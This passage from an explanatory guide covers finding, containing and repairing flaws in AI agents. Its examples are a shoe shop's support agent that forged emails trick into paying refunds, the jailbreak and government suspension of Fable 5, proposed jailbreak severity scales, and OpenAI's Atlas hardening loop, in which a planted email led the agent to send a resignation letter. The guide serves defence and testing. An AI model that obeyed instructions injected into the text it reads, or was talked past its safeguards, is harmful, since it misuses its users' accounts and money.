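| Remove a permission | Minutes to hours | Every attack that needs the permission | Staff have to do that part of the job |
| Roll back a change | Minutes to hours | Flaws that came in with the change | The improvement goes too |
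| Change instructions or settings | Hours to days | Some versions of the attack | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Add or retrain a classifier | Days to weeks | Attacks similar to its training examples | It blocks some honest requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | A wider family of attacks, but rarely all of it | The whole product needs testing again |
| Redesign the system | Weeks to months | A whole class of attack, if the new design leaves no opening | High cost, and possibly new flaws |

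A classifier here is a filter that is itself a trained AI model. It labels each request or reply as allowed or forbidden.

Removing a permission is quick and works however the attacker words the request. If the shoe shop's refund tool stops accepting calls from the agent, no email can make the agent issue a refund. Adding a line to the system prompt, such as "never trust a forwarded confirmation", is just as quick, but a better forgery may still fool the model, and the team would need many trials to find out how often.

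Rolling back is attractive when the team knows which change caused the flaw. The developer introduced the forged-confirmation flaw on 2 March, and the tester found it on 14 April. Restoring the whole product to its 1 March version would undo six weeks of other work, possibly including security repairs, so the shop should remove only the sentence that caused the flaw. A rollback does not help against a new attack technique that also works on the old version.

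The shop can't retrain its model, because the model belongs to the supplier. It can make every other fix in the table without asking anyone. Having the refund tool check the warehouse records was a small redesign that took ten days.

### Containment first, then a lasting repair

The shop left the refund flaw open during those ten days. It could have contained the flaw on 14 April by switching off the whole agent or by only stopping it from paying refunds. Both would have ended customers' and the shop's exposure after 40 days instead of 50. Switching off the agent would have left staff to answer 2,000 emails a day, which at three minutes each is 100 hours of work. Stopping only the agent's refunds would have left staff to check perhaps 60 refunds a day against the warehouse's records, which at five minutes each is five hours.

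Deleting the sentence about forwarded confirmations would have taken no staff time. But the older rule, that the warehouse must register the parcel first, also existed only as an instruction to the model, so a persuasive email might have led the model to break it too.

Containment makes the most difference when repairs are slow. The earlier example assumed daily testing, a 36-day repair time, and attackers who take 200 days on average to find a flaw. Those attackers had a 24% chance of finding the flaw before the company fixed it. If the company had fully contained each flaw within a day of discovering it, the chance would have been about 10%, even if the lasting repair still took 36 days.

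Containing a flaw isn't always worth the cost, though. Suppose the five hours of checking cost the shop $125 a day, and a thief who found the trick would take $5,000 before anyone noticed. Suppose also that, if nobody has found it yet, the chance of someone finding it on a given day is 0.5%. The expected loss is then $25 a day, so on money alone the shop might leave the refund tool on. But after 40 days of exposure there is an 18% chance that somebody knows the trick, so the shop should first compare every refund since 5 March with the warehouse's records. If it finds one false refund, it should contain the flaw that day. This calculation also covers only the shop's own money. When a flaw leaks customers' addresses, the customers bear the harm, and fixing the flaw doesn't undo the leak.

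Teams also have to build containment in advance. A switch that turns off only refunds takes some time to build and test, and a team that starts building it after a severe finding may end up switching off the whole agent.

### The Fable 5 suspension

The best-documented suspension of an AI model happened in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software.

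Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" frustrates some users, but it means someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches only low-risk behaviour.

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally told the US Treasury Secretary about the finding. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models.

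On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic as saying it received the order at 5:21pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59pm, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order.

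Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier on the reported behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its 12 June statement, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

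The government's technical case isn't public. Anthropic complained in a statement that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the administration described the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the directive came after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The documented reasons therefore concern who reported the jailbreak and how Anthropic responded, and don't establish what an attacker could have done with it.

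CNAS also attributes the findings to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, but Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If the government received others, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models might not cover them.

That comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. If the researchers asked for easy flaws, weaker models would find them too, and the same prompt might have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but it hasn't published a test on harder targets. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to resume selling Fable 5. The bypass looks minor on the available evidence, but an independent test of the technique on difficult code would be more convincing than either side's description.

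### Days of exposure for days of outage

| | With the suspension | If Fable 5 had stayed on until the same repair |
|---|---|---|
| Days the bypass was usable | About 3 | About 22 |
| Days without Fable 5 | About 19 | 0 |

The suspension replaced about 19 days of exposure with 19 days of outage. This assumes that the bypass had worked since release and that Anthropic would have finished the classifier just as quickly with the model still on. Anthropic doesn't say when the classifier was ready, and some of the time may have gone to review and negotiation, so 19 days is an upper limit on the repair time.

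If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the order wasn't worth the disruption. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and an attacker could have used it to find the same flaws. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to protect software, and the government approved its return to some of them only on 26 June. Nineteen days offline could have been justified if the bypass had unlocked abilities that no other public model had. The government had to decide before anyone outside Anthropic had published a test.

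With a way to check identities, Anthropic could have kept the model on for the customers the directive didn't affect. The shoe shop has a similar problem if its only switch turns off the whole agent.

The two sides also needed to agree on what would end the suspension. During the talks, Willison quoted an Axios report that one option was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though this might be impossible. Under that condition, the outage might never have ended. Blocking the reported technique in 99% of cases is a condition that engineers can meet and others can check.

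Even at a 99% block rate, a persistent attacker could get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and dozens of blocked attempts would form a pattern that its monitoring could detect. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in its Fable 5 documentation that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

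The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive. Anthropic hasn't published the false-positive rate. If one coding request in 100,000 uses the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra one in 1,000 of the others, it would block about 100 more honest requests for every attack request. Passing those requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm of each mistake, because the user still gets an answer.

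Later in the summer, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. This is independent evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong after the repair. There was no matching test from before 12 June, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new classifier contributed.

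### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. When Anthropic announced the model's return, it had started to draft a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Even experts work much faster |
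| Breadth | Works for one narrow target | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

A fuller draft from Anthropic adds the four scores to get a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

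The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used Java logging tool that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find Log4Shell that month, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0. Scores therefore need a date, because a jailbreak can become less severe even if the model behaves the same way and nobody fixes anything. A jailbreak can also become more severe overnight if somebody posts a secret technique online, which raises its discoverability.

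Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open flaw, like the shop's two harmless-looking features that together gave away gift cards. The rule protects against underrating a jailbreak, but adding up scores can also overrate one. A jailbreak that barely helps an attacker could reach a middling total because it is public and easy to use, and reviewers couldn't lower it.

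By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would have scored at or near the bottom of the proposed scale. Anthropic's proposal conveniently puts heavy weight on the criterion where its own case was strongest. The scale would have given the two sides a narrower question, which engineers could answer by running the same tasks on other models. It wouldn't have ended the argument, since they apparently disagreed about what the bypass could do.

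CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria a few days earlier. Two resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and a third covers how dangerous the unlocked content is. The fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long agent task. Depth is useful for products like the shop's because a trick that lasts one reply can do less damage than one that controls an agent for an hour.

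On 10 November, five months after the suspension, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* that the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system, which was still a proposal, is modelled on CVSS, the ten-point scale for software flaws. It would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which is close to Anthropic's first three criteria.

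Anthropic also opened a channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes it as more open than usual. Anyone can report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. But the programme pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks related to hacking. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. A developer with no channel may hear about a jailbreak late, or from a government.

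### From a score to a deadline

Anthropic commits to a response time only for jailbreaks at the top of its severity scale, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. It promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for these immediately after confirming the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. CNAS lists responses without times, ranging from patching the jailbreak, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

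A company needs two deadlines for each level, one for containment and one for the lasting repair. The shoe shop might choose these:

| Severity | Example | Contain within | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Any stranger can collect refunds, and the trick is on a forum | 1 hour | 7 days |
| High | The same trick, known only to the tester | 1 working day | 14 days |
| Medium | The agent reveals which courier has another customer's parcel | 7 days | 60 days |
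| Low | The agent is rude when provoked | No containment | Next planned release |

With a single deadline for containment and repair, engineers have a reason to rush out a weak patch or understate a flaw's severity. Once they have contained the flaw, they can take two weeks to repair it without leaving customers exposed. A flaw that will take months to repair needs the same containment deadline as any other of its severity, and probably a containment measure that staff can tolerate for that long.

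The deadline should run from when the report arrives. Anthropic's promise runs from when the company confirms the severity, which can be much later. If the shop takes five days to decide that a flaw is critical and then contains it in an hour, it has met a deadline that runs from confirmation, even though thieves had five days to exploit the flaw. When a report looks critical and includes a working example, it is safer to contain the flaw first and lift the containment if the example turns out to be harmless.

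### OpenAI's repair loop for Atlas

A developer that owns its model can also use attacks to retrain it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on websites for the user:

1. An automated attacker, a forerunner of GPT-Red, looks for prompt injections in a simulator that shows it the agent's full reasoning and actions.
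2. When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
3. Engineers use the records of the attacks to improve the surrounding safeguards, such as monitoring and the safety instructions that the model receives.
4. OpenAI releases the changes to users.

In one example, the attacker planted an email with instructions to resign. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen the agent. A security update in December 2025 gave all Atlas users a retrained model after the discovery of a new class of attacks.

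The loop combines fast and slow fixes. Engineers can change a monitor or an instruction without waiting for a training run, and later retraining may help the model resist related attacks that nobody wrote a rule for. How broadly it resists them depends on the variety of attacks used in training, since the PIPETTE study found that a large but repetitive collection can train a weaker defence. OpenAI also feeds techniques from real attackers into the loop, which should add some variety.

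OpenAI calls the loop rapid but gives no repair times. It doesn't say when the attacker found the new class of attacks, when each safeguard changed, or how often the attacks worked before and after the update. The loop may be much faster than an ordinary repair, but we can't compare its speed with Anthropic's 19 days or Cobalt's median of 36 days.

Users can contain some of the risk themselves in the meantime. OpenAI advises them to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need. If it isn't logged in to the user's email, for example, it can't send a resignation letter from that account. OpenAI also advises users to read the agent's confirmation requests before it buys something or sends an email, and to give it specific tasks.

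### Checking that a fix works

A fix ends the exposure only if it works, so someone has to attack the repaired product to check. The first test is to repeat the original attack on both the old and new versions. If the attack fails on both, its failure on the new version is not evidence that the fix works.

How many times a tester needs to repeat an attack depends on the kind of fix. The shop's refund tool now pays only if the warehouse has a record of the parcel. This check is ordinary code, so a tester can verify it with a handful of cases, such as a missing record, a record for another order and a parcel that has already been refunded. A classifier or a retrained model needs far more trials. If an attack still works 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that 20 attempts will all fail, and a tester who stops there would probably report that the flaw is gone.

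The next step is to test variants of the attack, including some that hide the text in a different place, such as an attachment. Someone other than the developer who wrote the fix should write these variants, because a developer tends to test the cases the fix was built to handle. CNAS recommends that the US government reproduce both a reported jailbreak and its variants, and try them on other companies' models too. The shop could likewise try the attack and its variants on any other agent it runs.

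The tester also needs to check that honest customers still get what they need. If a fix wrongly blocks 1% of emails, replaying 500 ordinary ones will almost certainly reveal it. But suppose the fix affects only customers who forward a genuine warehouse confirmation, and they send ten of the 2,000 daily emails. A random 500 would include only two or three of those. The shop should collect several dozen of them to test, since the fix is most likely to block these emails by mistake.

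The containment should be tested too. After the shop removes the agent's permission to pay refunds, a tester should try to get something of similar value another way, such as a gift card or a replacement pair of shoes. Once the lasting repair passes its tests, the shop can restore the permission for a small share of refunds first, while staff check each one against the warehouse's records for a few days. The original attack and its most different variants then go into the regression suite, along with a few of the honest emails, so that the tests catch later changes that reopen the flaw or make the fix so strict that it turns customers away.

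## How should a team divide its effort and set its intervals?

A team should run small tests whenever its product changes, schedule larger ones according to the harm the product could do, and reserve enough time to fix the problems it finds. Laws and industry rules give little guidance on this, because most apply only to certain kinds of company and the minimum testing frequencies they set are too low for a product that changes every two weeks.

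### Published intervals

Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* gives the most direct advice on AI agents, though it binds nobody. Three sets of rules bind particular groups:

- The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* is part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that the legal duties behind it would fall on 5 to 15 companies.
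- The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that handle card data. WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* reproduces its clause on penetration tests. Adyen's *Vulnerability scans are required at least once every three months* gives the interval for automated searches for known flaws.
- The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies, with lighter duties for the smallest. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, lists the events that call for extra tests.

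| | Fixed interval | Events that also call for action | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 3 months for high-risk agents, 6 for lower-risk ones | Model upgrade, new tool | Automated scanner |
| EU code | New risk report every 6 months for a company's most capable models, if they have changed | Material change to the model or its use, serious incident | Company staff and independent outsiders, with two exceptions |
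| PCI DSS | 3 months for scans, 12 for penetration tests | Significant change | For penetration tests, independent staff or outsiders |
| DORA | 1 year for systems behind critical functions, 3 years for a simulated attack on selected companies | Larger changes, upgrades, incidents | Independent staff or outsiders, with stricter rules for the simulated attack |

Microsoft's quarterly interval is for automated scans, so a team that copied it and did nothing else would be poorly protected. If each scan had a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, the average detection delay would be 258 days by the formula used earlier. At the 5% assumed for an overnight script, it would be nearly five years. A quarter is a sensible interval for two skilled people with two free weeks, but far too long for a script that costs almost nothing to run. Microsoft presents its intervals as a starting point and gives no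 data to support them. Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* also recommends a release gate for every new agent, which would catch some flaws before any scheduled scan.

The EU code ties testing to events more than to dates. Companies that sign it run light evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose. They complete a full assessment before release and repeat it before any deliberate change that materially undermines their case for the model's safety. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as the shoe shop's two-week engagement. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

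In PCI DSS, an "external" penetration test is an attack on internet-facing systems, and an employee may carry it out. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, an AI system in the standard's scope must meet the same requirements as other software. The shop can reduce its exposure by keeping card numbers from the agent and having it issue refunds through payment tokens, which stand in for the numbers.

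DORA's simulated attacks are much larger than anything the shop would need. They target live systems, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) calls for at least 12 weeks of active attack. Companies that use their own testers must hire outsiders for every third test, and banks that EU supervisors classify as significant must always use outsiders. A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. If a bank uses an AI company's agent for a critical function, their contract must oblige the company to cooperate in the bank's simulated attack.

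The EU's AI Act sets no fixed interval for adversarial tests. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and to August 2028 for others. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the delay mainly gives the EU more time. The shop's support agent isn't a high-risk system, but if the shop repurposed it to rank job applicants, the shop would take on a provider's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

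### Four questions that set the schedule

1. How often does the product change? The answer determines how much sprint testing the team needs. The team should count last quarter's changes to prompts, tools, data and permissions, as well as the supplier's model updates. If there were several a month, the suite should run automatically at every change. If there were one or two all quarter, an engineer can start it by hand.
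2. How much harm could the product do? The answer determines how often skilled people should attack it. The team should look at what the agent has permission to do, and assume that the model will sometimes give in. Quarterly engagements are a reasonable start for an agent that moves money or reads private records, and yearly ones for a chatbot that can only embarrass its owner.
3. How much assurance do outside parties need? The answer determines who does the testing. If a law or a contract sets an interval, the team has to treat it as a minimum. If nobody outside is asking, the company's own engineers can run most engagements, with outsiders brought in now and then for a fresh view.
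4. How many severe findings can the team repair in a quarter? The answer limits how much extra testing is worthwhile. If the number of open findings has grown for two quarters in a row, more tests will mostly lengthen the queue.

Even a team with a full repair queue should keep its release gate and keep looking for critical flaws, because it can still contain a flaw it has no time to repair. It should also look for ways to reduce the harm a flaw could do, which often takes less effort than more testing. If the refund tool could pay only the card that bought the shoes, a stranger would gain nothing from the gift-card trick.

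Here are starting points for three hypothetical products. They are judgements, and a team should adjust them once it has its own results:

| | Shoe-size chatbot | Shop's support agent | Bank's payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Twice a quarter | Every sprint | Every week |
| Worst likely harm | A wrong or rude answer | Stolen refunds, leaked addresses | Large transfers out of customers' accounts |
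| Who wants assurance | Nobody outside | Perhaps a payment company | The regulator |
| Regression suite | By hand at each change | Automatic at each change | Automatic at each change |
| Staging check | When it gains a new data source | Every sprint | Every release |
| Engagement | Yearly, by staff | Quarterly, by outsiders at least once a year | Quarterly, by outsiders at least twice a year, plus any simulated attack the regulator requires |

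### When a quarterly exercise is enough

A quarterly exercise with few tests in between suits a product that rarely changes. If each change has a 10% chance of introducing a severe flaw, a product with 60 changes a quarter gains six severe flaws on average, while one with two changes gains 0.2. With quarterly tests and a 36-day repair time, each flaw stays open for about 104 days. Counting one severe flaw open to users for one day as a flaw-day, the busy product accumulates about 625 flaw-days a quarter and the quiet one 21. Daily testing shortened the time each flaw stayed open by about 49 days in the earlier example, so it would prevent about 290 flaw-days a quarter on the busy product and 10 on the quiet one. For the quiet product, a careful test at each of the two changes would probably achieve most of that reduction.

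Even with few changes, a quarterly schedule is justified only if the supplier keeps the model fixed, or at least announces updates. If the agent acts on text from strangers, somebody also has to try new attack techniques on it between exercises.

The shop's support agent does not meet these conditions because it changes every sprint, reads emails and reviews from anyone, and pays refunds. With only a quarterly exercise, the forged-confirmation flaw of 2 March would stay open until the next engagement unless someone happened to find it first.

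### Events that should trigger a test

The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?* lists six kinds of change that a company must at least assess, including new software, a different flow of card data and a change of supplier. The company then decides whether each change is significant, so a busy team could easily decide that none of them is. The shop would do better to agree in advance what each event requires:

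| Event | Test it needs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the system prompt or settings | Regression suite, plus a staging check if the edit changes what the agent may do or whose claims it accepts | Before release |
| New tool, wider permission or higher refund limit | Staging check, with a person attacking the new feature for a day | Before release |
| New data source, such as product reviews | Staging check with planted instructions | Before release |
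| New model version | Whole suite, a fresh automated search and a staging check | Before the switch, or within a day if the supplier gave no notice |
| New supplier for the model or a filter | All of the above, and an earlier date for the next engagement | Before the switch |
| New published attack technique | An engineer adapts it to the agent in staging and stores a case | Within a week |
| Incident or near miss, at the shop or with a similar product | Reproduction in staging, then a search for variants | Same day |
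| New use, such as handling wholesale accounts | Engagement limited to the new use | Before launch |

The EU code has two triggers that a team could easily leave off its own list. One is an incident involving a similar model, even another company's. The other is a discovery that makes past evaluations look unreliable. For example, if researchers showed that the shop's judge model routinely missed leaks in Spanish, every clean result on Spanish emails would be in doubt, and the shop should rescore the old replies.

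Software can detect most changes to the shop's own product and start the right test. The shop can't rely on it to detect new attack techniques or incidents at other companies, so a named person needs about an hour a week to look for them.

### A 90-day plan for the support agent

The figures in this plan are illustrative. The shop has 600 hours for the quarter, including the time it buys from outside testers. For simplicity, an outside tester's hour counts the same as an employee's, though it usually costs more. The 90 days cover six two-week sprints and a few spare days.

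| Days | Sprint tests | Staging checks | External engagement | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 29–42 | 15 | 10 | 160 | 40 |
| 43–90 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 140 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 180 | 240 |

The remaining 30 hours are reserved for the trigger events. The suite runs at every change and every night without using staff time. The 15 hours a sprint go to reading failures, checking a sample of the judge's passes and writing new cases. A staging check takes about ten hours, including testing the isolation, planting hostile content and reading the logs.

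In the first four weeks, the shop agrees on the scope of the engagement with the two outside testers and resolves its oldest severe findings. It also tests the switch that stops refunds, in case the testers find something that can't wait. The testers then attack the agent for two weeks and report each severe finding the day they confirm it. They return for ten hours later in the quarter to retest the repairs.

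The plan puts the engagement in the middle of the quarter to leave time for repairs. If each repair takes 30 hours, including the retest and a stored test case, three severe findings need 90 hours. The plan has 140 repair hours left after day 42. If the testers came in the last two weeks instead, and the team had spread its repair hours evenly over the quarter, only about 37 hours would remain, enough to repair one of the three.

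The shop could borrow DORA's rule and hire outsiders for only every third engagement, with its own two engineers doing the others. Those engineers would need the same two weeks free of other work.

### Moving hours from testing to repair

With 240 hours for repair and 30 hours per finding, the shop can fix eight severe findings a quarter. If six severe flaws reach customers each quarter, the queue formula used earlier gives an average repair time of 45 days. If the shop's own tests can detect 60% of flaws and the rest wait for the engagement, the average detection delay is 39 days, as before.

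Now the shop moves hours from sprint tests and staging checks to repair. The table assumes that it drops its least useful tests first, so the first 60 hours cost it less coverage than the next 60:

| | Original plan | 60 hours moved | 120 hours moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs possible per quarter | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Share of flaws the shop's own tests can detect | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Average detection delay | 39 days | 44 days | 54 days |
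| Average repair time | 45 days | 22.5 days | 15 days |
| Average window of exposure | 84 days | 66 days | 69 days |

The first 60 hours help a lot because the repair queue is nearly full, so a little spare capacity greatly shortens the wait. The next 60 save only 7.5 days of repair time but add almost ten days of detection delay. Cobalt's survey can't show that continuous testing caused the faster repairs, so its 4.5-times figure isn't a reason to stay with the original plan.

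A team whose repairs take little work should keep its original division of hours. If each repair took 12 hours instead of 30, the original plan would allow 20 repairs a quarter, with an average repair time of about 6.4 days. Moving 60 hours to repair would cut that time by less than two days but add about five days of detection delay.

It also matters which tests the hours come from. The original plan has 504 flaw-days a quarter (six flaws for 84 days each), and moving 60 hours cuts this to about 398. But if the weaker tests let one more flaw a quarter reach customers, the repair queue would lengthen again and the total would rise to 517, slightly more than under the original plan. The shop should therefore protect the tests that can stop a release. It can take the hours from searches that keep finding the same kind of flaw, or from reports that nobody has had time to act on.

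If the shop can contain every severe flaw within a day of finding it, the average exposure is about 40 days under the original plan and 45 after moving 60 hours, so the move would do harm. However, customers lose the affected feature for longer while the repair waits in the queue. A team should put hours into repair first when it has flaws that it can't contain in a way that customers and staff will accept.

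### Measures worth tracking

Four measures are enough for most teams. Each of them can be gamed, and often without anyone meaning to deceive.

The most useful measure is a list of open severe findings by age. A team can make this list look better without fixing anything by downgrading a finding to medium, signing a statement that it accepts the risk, or closing an old ticket and opening a new one with today's date. The list should therefore show the tester's original rating next to any later one, include accepted risks until a fix is live, and count age from the first report.

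The share of severe findings caught before release shows whether the gate and staging checks work. If the shop finds six severe flaws before release and four afterwards, the share is 60%. It could raise the share to 86% by cancelling the engagement that would have found three of those four. Reporting the hours spent attacking the live product alongside the share would reveal that testing had been cut. A team can also inflate the share by filing one flaw five times before release, so it should count causes instead of tickets. With only ten findings a quarter, one finding moves the share by several points, so a year's trend is more informative than a quarter's change.

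The number of findings that return shows whether repairs last and whether the team stores its cases. A developer may honestly record a returning flaw as new because the email has different wording. Somebody who didn't write the original fix should decide whether the flaw is new, based on whether the attack exploits the same weakness. The number also falls if someone deletes a stored test that keeps failing, so the team needs to record every deleted case and the reason. SecurityBrief US reports that Microsoft has a tool, RAMPART, for turning red-team findings into repeatable tests, so teams have one less reason not to store them.

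The last measure is the number of external findings that the internal tests should have caught. The shop needs to define which findings count before the engagement starts. It might count a finding if its suite already had a case using the same technique, or if the technique had been on its chosen public list for at least a month. Without a rule, the people who run the internal tests will tend to call every finding new. A company can also keep the number low by hiring weak external testers or excluding the refund tool from the scope.

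A score of zero is therefore hard to interpret. According to WithPCI, the guidance in PCI DSS warns that a penetration test that finds nothing usually reflects shortcomings in the tester. But a good tester can also find nothing in a well-built product, so a manager who rejected every clean report would sometimes be wrong. Planting known flaws, as the shop might do to measure its detection rates, helps distinguish the two cases. A report of no other flaws deserves more trust if the testers found every planted one.
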